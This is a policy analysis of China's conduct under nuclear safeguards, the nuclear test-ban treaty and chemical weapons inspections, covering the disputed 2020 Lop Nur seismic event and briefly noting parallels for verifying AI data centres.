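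The Chinese government has nonetheless encouraged other countries to sign the Additional Protocol. In *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Safeguards* (2010), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported making the protocol universal and noted that China had been the first nuclear-weapon state to complete the procedures for its own. The ministry did not mention that most of the countries it was addressing would have to admit inspectors under their protocols, while China does not have to.

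### How many plants do inspectors visit?

In 2022, two Chinese plants, a power reactor and an enrichment plant, were under safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024), which cites the IAEA's annual report. It adds that the agency does not publish how many inspections it makes in nuclear-weapon states, so outsiders can't tell how often inspectors go to either plant.

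By the Chinese government's count, it had put nine facilities on the list of those the IAEA may inspect by 2004. If the list is still about that long, the IAEA has selected only a small part of what it could inspect. China has kept building reactors each year, so even nine plants are now a small share of the total. According to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA does full-scope review of China's nuclear facilities* (2025), China had 59 power reactors operating, 32 under construction and 21 planned in July 2025. One reactor under safeguards is less than 2 per cent of the 59, although the two figures are three years apart.

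The IAEA mission that ExchangeMonitor reported was a 12-day review of nuclear safety, the first of its kind since 2016. It shows that China welcomes foreign experts when the subject is accident prevention. Such reviews do not account for nuclear material, though the article's headline could give the impression that the IAEA now inspects everything.

China is only partly responsible for the low number of its plants under safeguards. The IAEA has a limited budget, and it agreed with China in the preamble to their safeguards agreement that it should spend no more there than the agreement's purpose required. Russia told the negotiators in 1996 that inspecting all the nuclear facilities of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states would be tremendously expensive. The agency also learns less from visiting a Chinese power reactor than from visiting a similar one in Japan, because China already has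 nuclear weapons and may legally make more material for them. The fair criticism of China is that it has kept control of the list of eligible plants. It is unknown whether China would welcome inspectors at many more plants, because the IAEA has had little reason to ask.

The IAEA's yearly conclusions are just as limited. According to Hiroshima for Global Peace, the agency concluded for 2022 that the material under safeguards in the five nuclear-weapon states "remained in peaceful activities or had been withdrawn as provided for in the agreements". Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports almost the same wording for 2024. That conclusion would be correct even if China had moved all of its own safeguarded material into its weapons programme, as long as it had sent the required notices.

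The 2022 statement reported no withdrawals of material from selected facilities in France, Russia or the United Kingdom, but it did not report this for China or the United States. This suggests that at least one of the two had withdrawn material, though the statement gives no quantities or reasons.

A Chinese withdrawal of uranium from safeguards may have a civilian explanation. Enrichment plants supply uranium to fuel factories. If a factory is not under safeguards, a plain reading of Article 12 would count each delivery to it as a withdrawal, even if the uranium ends up in a civilian reactor. A withdrawal listed in the IAEA's statement is therefore not evidence of military use. Outsiders could tell civilian from military withdrawals only if China or the IAEA published where the material went, and Article 5 requires China's consent before the IAEA can publish even a summary of the material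 under safeguards.

### Plutonium, reprocessing and fast reactors

The gap in inspection matters most for plutonium. Reprocessing plants extract plutonium from spent fuel, and it can be used in new fuel or in bombs. The 2022 list of safeguarded plants contains no Chinese reprocessing plant.

For about two decades, China voluntarily published a little information about its civilian plutonium. In 1997 it agreed with eight other countries on guidelines for managing plutonium, which the IAEA circulated as INFCIRC/549. Under these guidelines, each country declares its civilian stock of separated plutonium once a year. Nobody inspects the stock to check the figure, so the declarations are a confidence-building measure. China's last declaration reported about 41 kilograms at the end of 2016. As of 2025, it had published nothing for later years.

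China has offered little public explanation for ending its annual declarations of civilian plutonium. The guidelines are not a treaty, so it broke no legal obligation. One possible reason is secrecy about the site, because China's pilot reprocessing plant is in the Jiuquan nuclear complex in Gansu province, where China once made plutonium for weapons. A more worrying possibility is that China wants to keep the option of using civilian plutonium in warheads. American officials have raised this concern as China's arsenal has grown, while Chinese officials say the programme is for energy. Either explanation fits the decision to stop, which came before a planned large increase in plutonium production that would have made the annual figures much more informative.

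The pilot plant can process about 50 tonnes of spent fuel a year, roughly what two or three large reactors discharge. China has been building larger plants in Gansu, each designed for 200 tonnes a year, and the first was due to open around the mid-2020s. Spent fuel is about 1 per cent plutonium, so 200 tonnes a year would yield about 2 tonnes of plutonium, nearly 50 times the stock China last declared.

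China plans to use the plutonium in fast reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume if their operators surround the core with a layer of uranium. Plutonium formed in this layer is particularly suitable for weapons. China has run a small experimental fast reactor near Beijing since 2010. It began building two larger ones, of 600 megawatts each, at Xiapu in Fujian province in 2017 and 2020. Outside analysts concluded from satellite images that the first had started up in 2023. Russia supplied that reactor's initial fuel, which was enriched uranium, and China's Additional Protocol does not oblige China to report this trade.

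None of this shows that China is diverting civilian plutonium, and it could make plutonium for weapons in dedicated military reactors instead. But inspection could answer part of the question, and the 1988 agreement already contains suitable rules. For a plant that handles plutonium, Article 78 limits routine inspection to 30 × √E inspector-days a year, where E is the plant's yearly throughput in effective kilograms (one kilogram of plutonium counts as one). A reprocessing plant that extracted 2,000 kilograms a year could receive up to about 1,340 inspector-days, enough to keep four or five inspectors there full time. The IAEA would have to give only 24 hours' notice of a routine visit. China would first have to add the plant to its list, and the IAEA would have to select it and pay for the inspectors.

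## What did China accept and resist in the nuclear test ban?

Under the 1988 safeguards agreement, inspectors go only to plants on a list that China controls. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would let them go anywhere in China where the evidence pointed to a nuclear explosion. China signed it in 1996 after more than two years of bargaining over who could send inspectors and on what evidence. China has not ratified the treaty, which has yet to enter into force, so there have been no inspections under it. But China does host monitoring stations that send data abroad. In February 2026 the United States used a reading from a station in Kazakhstan to accuse China of a secret test.

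### How the treaty would catch a test

Checking for nuclear tests starts with the CTBTO's sensor network, which sends its recordings to a data centre in Vienna. Analysts there work out when and where each event happened. According to the CTBTO (2026), the network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, points out that the treaty leaves it to member states, not the analysts, to judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

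If an event looks suspicious, a member can ask the country concerned to explain it, and that country has 48 hours to answer. A member can also skip this step and request an on-site inspection.

The request goes to an Executive Council of 51 member states, which must decide within 96 hours. An inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. Inspectors would reach the country within six days of the request. They could search up to 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 kilometres across, for 60 days, and could ask for up to 70 more. They would listen for aftershocks, measure radiation and sample gas seeping out of the ground. Drilling would need a second vote, passed by a majority of the council. The host could close off areas of up to 4 square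 kilometres each, and 50 square kilometres in total, and negotiate access to them.

### What China wanted in Geneva

The negotiations began at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in January 1994. China conducted six nuclear tests during the talks and announced a moratorium only after the last, on 29 July 1996. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that followed the talks, reported that they could not finish before 1996 partly because China wanted to keep testing. China also asked for clauses on no-first-use of nuclear weapons and on security assurances for countries without them, but the final treaty contains neither.

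Medeiros (2001) writes that the American and Chinese positions looked irreconcilable at first. One dispute was over China's demand that the ban exempt peaceful nuclear explosions. China argued that a developing country should not give up a technology that might one day help with mining or energy. Almost everyone else objected that a nuclear device for digging a canal is physically a bomb, and that a country could test weapons under the exemption. In June 1996 China agreed to drop the demand for the time being. The treaty includes a face-saving clause that lets a conference reconsider the matter ten years after entry into force, but any single member can block a change.

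The second dispute was over what evidence could justify an inspection. The United States wanted to be able to request inspections based on its own national technical means, such as satellites and sensors. China wanted requests to be based only on data from the international network. It had far fewer satellites than the United States and feared that a rival could use secret intelligence as a pretext to get inside its military sites. It also proposed adding satellites to the network, which would have given every member some of the data the United States could already collect.

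China lost most of this argument as well. Article IV allows an inspection request to rest on the network's data, on a state's own technical information or on both. The state must have collected its information in keeping with international law, and reports from spies don't count because they aren't technical. The treaty leaves out satellite monitoring, though members may consider adding it later.

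China did better on the vote. The United States wanted inspections to go ahead unless the council stopped them, whereas China wanted the council to approve each one by a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes. The chairman's draft of June 1996 required a simple majority of 26 votes. China rejected this, and in August the Americans agreed to 30. The four extra votes matter because the treaty gives only 17 council seats to two regional groups, one for North America and Western Europe and one for Eastern Europe. Even if all 17 voted for an inspection in China, which is unlikely because Russia belongs to the Eastern European group, 13 more votes would have to come from Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East, where China has more influence.

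The council may also punish a state for a frivolous or abusive inspection request by charging it for the preparations or suspending its right to request another.

China's other late success was the rule for entry into force, which Russia and Britain also wanted. The treaty takes effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs notes that they include India, Pakistan and Israel. India had said before the talks ended that it would not sign, so the rule's supporters knew they might be postponing the treaty and its inspections indefinitely.

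CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, by the Chinese specialist Zou Yunhua, lists two issues on which China "adhered toughly" to its position late in the talks: the abuse of inspections and the rule for entry into force. China's demand to allow peaceful nuclear explosions is not on the list, so it may have been a bargaining chip. The positions China held to the end are better evidence of its priorities. It could accept inspectors on its territory at short notice, but not if the United States and its allies could send them without other countries' support. The same dispute would arise over AI, since a government that suspected an undeclared data centre would probably be relying on its own satellites and intelligence.

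### Signed but not ratified

China signed the test ban treaty on 24 September 1996, the first day it could, but has not ratified it. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) lists the treaty among those that China "has joined", which overstates China's commitment.

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose while ratification is pending. For the test ban, this means not testing, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a study from the German foreign-policy institute SWP. China's signature doesn't yet oblige it to answer questions within 48 hours or admit an inspection team.

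The government sent the treaty to China's legislature around 2000 and has since attributed the delay in ratifying it to the legislature's review. This explanation is doubtful, because China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty seven months after its premier announced the decision, and the legislature does not usually delay what the leadership wants.

Most outsiders think China is waiting for the United States to ratify the treaty, which the Senate rejected in 1999. China may also want to keep the option of testing. SWP counts 45 Chinese tests against 1,054 American and 715 Soviet ones, so China has much less data for checking its computer models of warheads. Both explanations could be true, since a country with few tests loses more than its rivals by binding itself first. China's ratification would not bring the treaty into force, because nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing,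 including Russia's, which it withdrew in 2023.

### The stations in China

China agreed to host 11 monitoring stations and one laboratory that analyses radioactive samples. In April 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that all of them stood complete except an infrasound station in Beijing, which still lacked a site. (Infrasound is sound too low for people to hear.)

The CTBTO has certified six of the 11 stations as meeting its technical standards. The first, around the end of 2016, was the station at Lanzhou that samples the air for radioactive particles. Similar stations in Beijing and Guangzhou and two seismic stations, at Hailar and Lanzhou, followed by early 2018. No more were certified for over seven years, until the infrasound station at Kunming in August 2025. Certification of seismic stations in Xi'an and Shanghai began that October.

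All five of the Chinese stations then certified stopped sending data in 2018 and resumed by the end of August 2019. In April 2020 the American government complained that China often blocked its data, and the CTBTO replied that there had been no interruption since the previous August. China broke no rule during the gap, because a treaty that is not in force can't oblige anyone to send data. But the episode shows that voluntary monitoring is unreliable when the host can switch it off. Given the CTBTO's reply, the stations were probably still transmitting in June 2020, the month of the alleged test.

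China also helps pay for the system, and says it has been the second-largest contributor since 2020 and has always paid on time. SWP noted in August 2026 that the American contribution for the year was still outstanding.

These stations are China's closest precedent for the monitoring devices that researchers propose for AI data centres, but the likeness is limited. Chinese institutions operate them, and they monitor the whole planet, whereas a power meter on a Chinese data centre would monitor only China. None of the stations is close to Lop Nur, the dried-up lake region in Xinjiang where China tested its bombs. The seismic station at Lanzhou is about twice as far from it as the one in Kazakhstan.

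China has also helped prepare for on-site inspections. It took part in negotiating the inspectors' manual and hosted an inspection workshop in Yangzhou in 2013. For the CTBTO's large exercise in Jordan in 2014, it supplied experts and equipment, including a mobile detector for argon-37. This radioactive gas forms when neutrons from an underground explosion strike calcium in the rock, and very little of it occurs naturally. China's work shows technical competence and an interest in shaping the rules, but it is weaker evidence of its willingness to be inspected, because the CTBTO's two full-scale exercises, in Kazakhstan and Jordan, both took place outside China.

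### The signal of 22 June 2020

American suspicions about Lop Nur became public in August 2019, when the State Department reported that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018" but did not allege a violation, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Satellite images from the following years showed new tunnels, roads and boreholes at the site. Similar work was going on at the American and Russian test sites.

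On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had hidden its tests by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity. Gas from the explosion expands into the empty space before it reaches the rock, so it crushes less rock and sends out weaker seismic waves.

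The CTBTO answered the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur, had recorded a signal of magnitude 2.75. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The CTBTO then confirmed that its network had picked up two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC. They were far below 500 tonnes, and it could not assess their cause with confidence. The CTBTO's two statements are compatible because the first concerned only what the network can identify as a nuclear test, but that statement could easily give the impression that there had been no signal.

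NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, examined the signal independently. Compressional waves, which push and pull the rock, were strong compared with shear waves, which move it sideways. Explosions tend to produce this pattern, but small earthquakes can too, especially in the records of a single station. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

Osugi reports that NORSAR put the signal at the equivalent of 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT. A cavity would make the true figure larger. Liang cites a 2012 study by the American National Academies, which found that decoupling could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of up to 70 in salt and perhaps 20 to 40 in hard rock such as the granite at Lop Nur. If China did use a cavity there:

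true yield = apparent yield × decoupling factor

This gives a range of 60 tonnes (3 × 20) to 600 tonnes (15 × 40). SWP starts from the State Department's estimate of 10 tons, arrives at 200 to 400, and argues that a yield that large points to a nuclear explosion, because legal experiments with conventional explosives are smaller. The argument is close to circular, because the yield is large only if there was a cavity, and the main reason to think there was one is the belief that China was hiding a nuclear test.

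SWP's better argument is that a cavity may collapse soon after an explosion, which would explain a second signal 12 seconds after the first. However, the coordinates that the CTBTO published for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart, which is too far for the second event to be the collapse of a cavity left by the first. The coordinates may be badly wrong, since NORSAR also could not fix the location precisely, but in that case they are weak evidence that either event happened at the test site.

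Small signals are common in this part of China. For *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026), the seismologist Kitov reprocessed the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020 with a more sensitive method, which looks for waveforms resembling those of known past events. He found 30 events in the region, nearly all of which the routine analysis had missed. Twenty fell between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, a period that includes the alleged test, and this timing suggested mining and other industry to him. Human analysts have not reviewed his list, and it does not single out any event as a test. Satellite images were also inconclusive, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

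Seismologists can tell earthquakes from nuclear tests much better when the signal is stronger. A magnitude 4.8 event near Lop Nur in February 2022 produced waves roughly a hundred times larger than those of the June 2020 event. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared the 2022 event's waveforms with older records and found that it looked more like past earthquakes than past tests. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to get better at detecting low-yield nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the method that China allegedly used.

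The public evidence justifies suspicion, but it doesn't establish that China tested. American agencies may know more. They believe China conducted a series of very small tests, according to a March 2026 Washington Post report relayed in UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban*, but they have not published their evidence.

China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said that the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that American testing would resume, so the charge is not absurd, but it does not explain the seismic signal. China could have released recordings from its domestic seismic stations, some of which are much closer to Lop Nur than the one in Kazakhstan. By August 2026 it had not responded to calls for more openness and, in SWP's judgement, had offered no convincing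 other explanation.

The denial may also depend on what counts as an explosion, which the treaty does not define. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control expert at Middlebury College, suggests in OPB's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) that China and Russia may think the treaty permits very small chain reactions. Liang writes that the negotiators all understood it to ban any self-sustaining chain reaction. A loose reading might allow an experiment with a tiny yield, but hardly one with a yield of several hundred tonnes.

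A criminal case has made cooperation between seismologists harder. China has held Youlin Chen, a Boston-based scientist who studies how to detect nuclear tests, since November 2024 and has charged him with espionage. *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026) reports that officials have interrogated him more than 100 times about his work. His supporters suspect a connection with the alleged test, but no public evidence confirms it. China says it is handling the case according to law. Either way, the case is likely to worry others in his field, because Chen had used data from Chinese stations and worked openly with Chinese colleagues.

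### What inspectors could have found

If the treaty had been in force in June 2020 and the United States had immediately asked for an inspection, a team could have been in China by the end of the month. Xenon-133, another gas that nuclear explosions produce, loses half its radioactivity every five days and argon-37 every 35 days, so both might still have been detectable. Kitov notes that gas from an explosion in hard rock can always escape through cracks. Finding argon-37 in the soil above a fresh tunnel would have been close to proof of a test, but finding none would have been weaker evidence that there had been no test, because a deep, well-sealed explosion may leak very little.

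If the CTBTO's coordinates are right, the two events were too far apart to fit inside one inspection area, which can be no more than 50 kilometres across. The United States would also have needed 30 votes for a request that rested on one faint signal and on intelligence it might not have wanted to share. It made no specific public accusation for more than five years, by which time the radioactive gases had decayed away. A team that went now would have to look for a cavity or drill for longer-lived debris, and distinguish what it found from the remains of China's declared underground tests at the same site.

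None of this was possible because the treaty was not in force, and China is only one of the countries responsible for that. But governments can invite visitors without a treaty. The Biden administration invited observers from the other nuclear-weapon states to the American test site in Nevada, and SWP reports that China and Russia both declined. Accepting would have revealed little about China's own program, since the site was American, but China would then have found it harder to refuse a return visit to Lop Nur.

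## How has China behaved under chemical weapons inspections?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most intrusive inspection agreement in force in China, and it applies to China on the same terms as to the other 192 members. China must declare every plant that meets the treaty's criteria, and it can't withdraw one to keep inspectors out, as it can under its nuclear agreement. It has received more than 700 inspections since 1997, and there is no public sign that it obstructed any of them. The inspections took place at sites that China had declared, and more than a quarter concerned weapons that Japan had left behind. China has objected much more strongly to the inspectorate's newer power to name who used chemical weapons.

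### The Yinhe

China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. That summer, four years before the treaty took effect, the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for poison gas to Iran. The alleged cargo was thiodiglycol, used to make mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, used to make nerve agents. Both chemicals also have ordinary uses, such as in inks and pesticides.

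China angrily denied the charge. American warships and planes tracked the ship around the Gulf while diplomats spent days persuading governments there to let it dock, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. No treaty gave the United States the right to search a Chinese ship, so the governments involved had to work out a procedure. Under the plan reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993), the ship would dock at the Saudi port of Dammam and Saudi officials would direct the search.

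Chinese and Saudi inspectors searched all 600 containers with American observers present. On 4 September the State Department conceded that the search had found no evidence of the chemicals. China demanded an apology for American "bullying". The United States called the affair "unfortunate" but did not apologize. An editorial in the Los Angeles Times (1993) criticized that word for leaving out how embarrassing the affair was.

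Chinese officials and scholars have cited the Yinhe affair ever since as proof that a powerful state can act on wrong intelligence and face no consequences for the mistake. At the test-ban talks, which opened in Geneva four months after the search, China tried to keep foreign intelligence out of inspection requests. The affair probably hardened that position. China still ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, even though the convention lets a member requesting a challenge inspection rely on its own intelligence, including reports from spies.

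The search also helped China. Because Americans were on the dock, their government could hardly dispute the result, and the accusation collapsed within days. The allegation that China conducted a nuclear test in June 2020 remains unresolved because nobody has inspected the Lop Nur test site.

### What China sought in the negotiations

The negotiators in Geneva finished the convention in September 1992. Their hardest problem was the challenge inspection. In 1984 the United States had proposed that inspectors be allowed to go anywhere at short notice, but by 1991 it had retreated to a version with managed access, partly to protect its own military secrets. China wanted the Executive Council to approve each request before inspectors set out. It also wanted protection for sensitive sites unrelated to chemical weapons, and some defence against abuse.

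China got much of what it wanted on the last two points. Managed access protects sensitive sites, and the council can make a state that abuses the procedure pay for the inspection. China lost on the first point, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the council's 41 members vote to stop it.

How hard it would be for China to block an inspection depends on who sits on the council. Ten seats belong to Western Europe, North America and a few others such as Australia. If the United States accused China while both held seats, as they normally do, neither could vote, and China would need 31 of the other 39 members to vote against the inspection. The nine remaining Western members could guarantee the inspection by not voting against it.

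China would also have little say over who the inspectors were. A member can reject names on the OPCW's list in advance, but once it has received notice of an inspection, it cannot object to anyone on the team. It may turn away an observer from the accusing state, but the final report will record the refusal.

When China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, it attached a declaration warning other members not to abuse challenge inspections at the expense of security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. Even so, it accepted that these inspections could go ahead without prior approval by the council, a rule it refused three years later for nuclear tests. The Yinhe incident came between the two decisions and may explain part of the difference. But China had asked for prior approval even before the Yinhe sailed, and had given way. The stakes probably explain more, since China was abandoning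 chemical weapons and keeping nuclear ones.

China also demanded that the treaty address the Japanese chemical shells buried in its soil. The final text requires a state that abandoned chemical weapons on another state's territory to destroy them and to supply the money, experts and equipment.

### Routine inspections since 1997

When China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, it declared that it had once had a small chemical weapons programme. Meier and Staack (2022) write in *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control* that China declared and dismantled the programme in line with the convention's rules. The declarations are confidential, so outsiders can't check how complete they were. In 2003 American officials alleged that China had not acknowledged the full extent of its past work, but they did not publish their evidence.

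Most inspections since then have been routine visits to civilian industry. The procedure depends on which chemicals the site handles. The convention sorts the most important chemicals into three lists, called schedules.

- Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, mustard gas and other substances with hardly any civilian use. A country may make them only in small amounts, for purposes such as testing gas masks.
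- Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some industrial uses, including thiodiglycol.
- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, including thionyl chloride.

The rules also cover plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to weapons.

A Schedule 2 site gets at least 48 hours' notice, and inspectors may stay for 96 hours. Schedule 3 sites and the other plants get five days' notice, and the visit normally lasts one day. Inspectors walk through the plant, compare the records with the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. A cheating company could remove much of the evidence in five days, so these visits are better at confirming an honest declaration than at catching a careful violator.

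China has the world's largest chemical industry. For 2022 it declared 1,450 plant sites, 1,390 of them large enough for inspection, or about 28 per cent of the world total, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023). Under the convention, each country can receive at most 20 inspections a year at Schedule 3 sites and other plants combined. China received 33 industry inspections in each of three consecutive years, according to its OPCW delegation's *Statement By the Head of the Chinese Delegation During the General Debate* (2025). At least 13 a year must therefore have been at sites handling the more dangerous chemicals on Schedules 1 and 2. At 33 a year, inspectors would need 42 years to visit every eligible Chinese plant once, though they visit the riskier ones more often.

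*China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) gives the latest total, more than 726 inspections by July 2025. For industry alone, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation* (Shen, 2026) gives more than 540 by March 2026, with "zero outstanding issue recorded".

China's inspection figures are inconsistent and may be incomplete. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the General Debate* (2023), a speech given in May 2023, described 621 inspections as industrial. The ministry's report, published a day earlier, counted 475 industrial inspections and 146 at sites with abandoned Japanese weapons. Those add up to 621, so the total has no separate count of visits to China's own former weapons plants. The ministry must have put these under another heading or left them out.

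The claim that inspectors found no outstanding issues also comes from China, and the OPCW keeps its inspection reports confidential. But the German academics Meier and Staack agree that routine inspections have run without major problems. The American government has good reason to publicise obstruction, though its main complaint against China concerns something else.

One of the inspected sites is the single small facility where China may make Schedule 1 chemicals for protective research. It belongs to the military's Institute of Chemical Defence, part of the Academy of Military Sciences. OPCW staff made a technical visit there in June 2019. Inspections of this site are the best precedent in the chemical record for letting foreigners into a Chinese military laboratory, but the inspectors' task is narrow. They check small amounts of known substances at a facility that China has declared.

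China hosts inspectors through a large bureaucracy. A joint committee of seventeen government bodies coordinates the visits, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs the office that handles daily business. Provinces have their own offices, as do cities and counties in regions with a lot of chemical industry. Companies declare their production through an online system. This arrangement makes inspections run smoothly, but it also lets officials prepare a company before the inspectors arrive.

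China could easily have used the pandemic as an excuse to keep inspectors out, since for a time few foreigners could enter the country. In early 2022, it agreed to a temporary arrangement with the OPCW, and it received 14 Schedule 2 inspections and one Schedule 1 inspection that year. Normal inspections resumed in 2023. The 2022 inspections are better evidence of China's willingness than the totals are, because China could have refused them with few consequences.

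The open disagreements are about the burden of inspections. China wants any reform of industry inspection to add no work for companies and to spread visits evenly across regions. It receives more inspections than any other country, as it often points out, but relatively few per plant. It has 28 per cent of the eligible plants and gets about 14 per cent of the roughly 240 industry inspections that the OPCW carries out in a normal year. China also objects to the United States putting a Chinese laboratory that analyses samples for the OPCW on a list of military end users, who face American export restrictions.

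### The weapons Japan left behind

Japanese troops used chemical weapons widely in China during the Second World War. The Chinese government counts 1,791 documented instances and more than 200,000 casualties. When the war ended, the Japanese army buried or dumped its remaining stocks. Chinese authorities have found these weapons in more than 120 places across 18 provinces and regions, and attribute more than 2,000 poisonings since 1945 to them.

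China declared the chemical weapons that Japan's army had left there in May 1997, and two years later Japan accepted in a memorandum that it had to destroy them. Their history is still disputed. Global Times' *OPCW's visit to China offers an objective view* complains that some Japanese claim their army handed the weapons over to the Chinese at the surrender. This matters legally because the convention counts weapons as abandoned only if the other country did not consent to their being there. The Japanese government has not relied on this argument, and it still has to pay for the destruction.

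The destruction of the chemical weapons Japan abandoned in China is far behind schedule. Japan missed deadlines in 2007, 2012, 2016 and 2022, and the current plan ends in 2027. Japanese and Chinese teams had destroyed 65,903 items by March 2023. The Chinese delegation described this as less than a fifth of those known, which implies a total of more than 329,000. China blames a lack of money and effort and says Japan has not provided full information on burial sites. In November 2026 its delegation said Japan had cut its budget for the task by 22 per cent that year, according to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026). These are China's figures. Some of the delay arises because the shells are corroded, leaking and scattered, and some lie under water. The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, called the task difficult but said it must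 be accomplished.

China benefits from inspections of the chemical weapons Japan abandoned in China, because inspectors document Japan's progress in destroying them for an international audience and the OPCW's Executive Council regularly discusses it. China has invited council delegations to the sites since 2013, most recently in September 2026. The State Council Information Office counted 701 inspections in China by the end of 2024, 508 of them industrial. Judging by the ministry's breakdown from the year before, nearly all of the other 193 were at the abandoned weapons sites. China's diplomats ask the OPCW to monitor the abandoned weapons more and, in the same speeches, ask it not to add to the burden on Chinese industry.

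Even so, the visits take foreign inspectors to remote parts of the north-east. They also check China's conduct to some extent, since China was storing about 32,300 of the munitions in 2023, though nobody suspects it of wanting to keep them. The visits show that China will readily open its territory when another country has to answer for what inspectors find.

### The team that names the culprit

OPCW investigators looking into attacks in Syria could at first say whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. In June 2018 the convention's members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify the perpetrators, and the organisation set up the Investigation and Identification Team. China voted against the change, and then against the OPCW's budget five years running because the budget funded the team. As the second-largest contributor, China still paid the OPCW more than €39 million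 in that period.

China gives three main reasons. It argues that naming perpetrators goes beyond the convention's existing procedure for investigating alleged use, which all members agreed on. It objects to the vote because the OPCW traditionally decides by consensus. And it says the team relies on evidence without a secure chain of custody, meaning a record of who held each sample from collection to laboratory.

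The first argument has some basis, since the convention does not explicitly give inspectors the power to assign blame. But the rules on alleged use require investigators to report anything that might identify the origin of the weapons, such as impurities in a sample. The drafters evidently did not want inspectors to ignore the question of who was responsible.

The argument that members should decide by consensus is weaker. The convention lets them decide by a two-thirds majority when they can't agree, and the 2018 vote easily passed that threshold. A strict consensus rule would also have let Syria veto an investigation of itself. *China's Position Paper on Upholding Multilateralism, Solidarity and Cooperation at the OPCW* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) asks members to return to consensus but does not address that problem.

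The complaint about evidence is the most serious. Investigators could not safely reach some attack sites and had to use samples that others had collected. To address this, the team compares samples with medical records, witness accounts, munition fragments and the chemical signature of Syria's declared stocks, and it claims only "reasonable grounds to believe" its conclusions. By that standard, it has blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, including the one at Douma in 2018, and Islamic State for one at Marea in 2015. China declared in its 2023 report that the team would never reach a conclusion that could stand the test of facts, which suggests that better samples would not have changed China's vote.

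China has accepted attribution before, voting in the UN Security Council in August 2015 for a joint UN and OPCW team with the same task. The council had to renew the team's mandate, which ended in 2017 when Russia vetoed an extension. China also has a veto on the council but none at the OPCW, so its objection to attribution by the OPCW seems to be partly about who controls the investigators. Meier and Staack see China's votes against it as support for Russia's protection of Syria. That is also plausible, and China could have both motives.

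Bashar al-Assad's government, which caused the dispute, fell in December 2024, but the dispute has continued. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* describes the new Syrian authorities as working with the OPCW on gaps in the old regime's declaration. Britain wants the attribution work to continue. In March 2026, Shen repeated that this work exceeds the convention's mandate and that China opposes making it permanent.

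### American doubts and the inspection nobody has requested

The American complaint about China's own conduct concerns its research on toxins and "pharmaceutical-based agents". These agents are drugs such as strong anaesthetics and relatives of fentanyl, which can incapacitate or kill people who breathe them in. Because of this work, the State Department could not conclude that China had fully met its obligations, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a later edition of the department's findings said China "appears to be violating" the convention. The public evidence supports only the earlier, weaker charge. The convention allows research on toxic chemicals for medicine, protection and law enforcement, so whether the Chinese work is legal depends on its purpose and the quantities involved.

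China rejects the American reports as baseless and points to its inspection record. For years it also replied that the United States was the only declared possessor that had not finished destroying its stockpile, which was true until July 2023. The inspection record doesn't disprove the charge, because routine inspectors visit declared industrial plants and one small military facility, and research on unlisted drugs would probably happen elsewhere.

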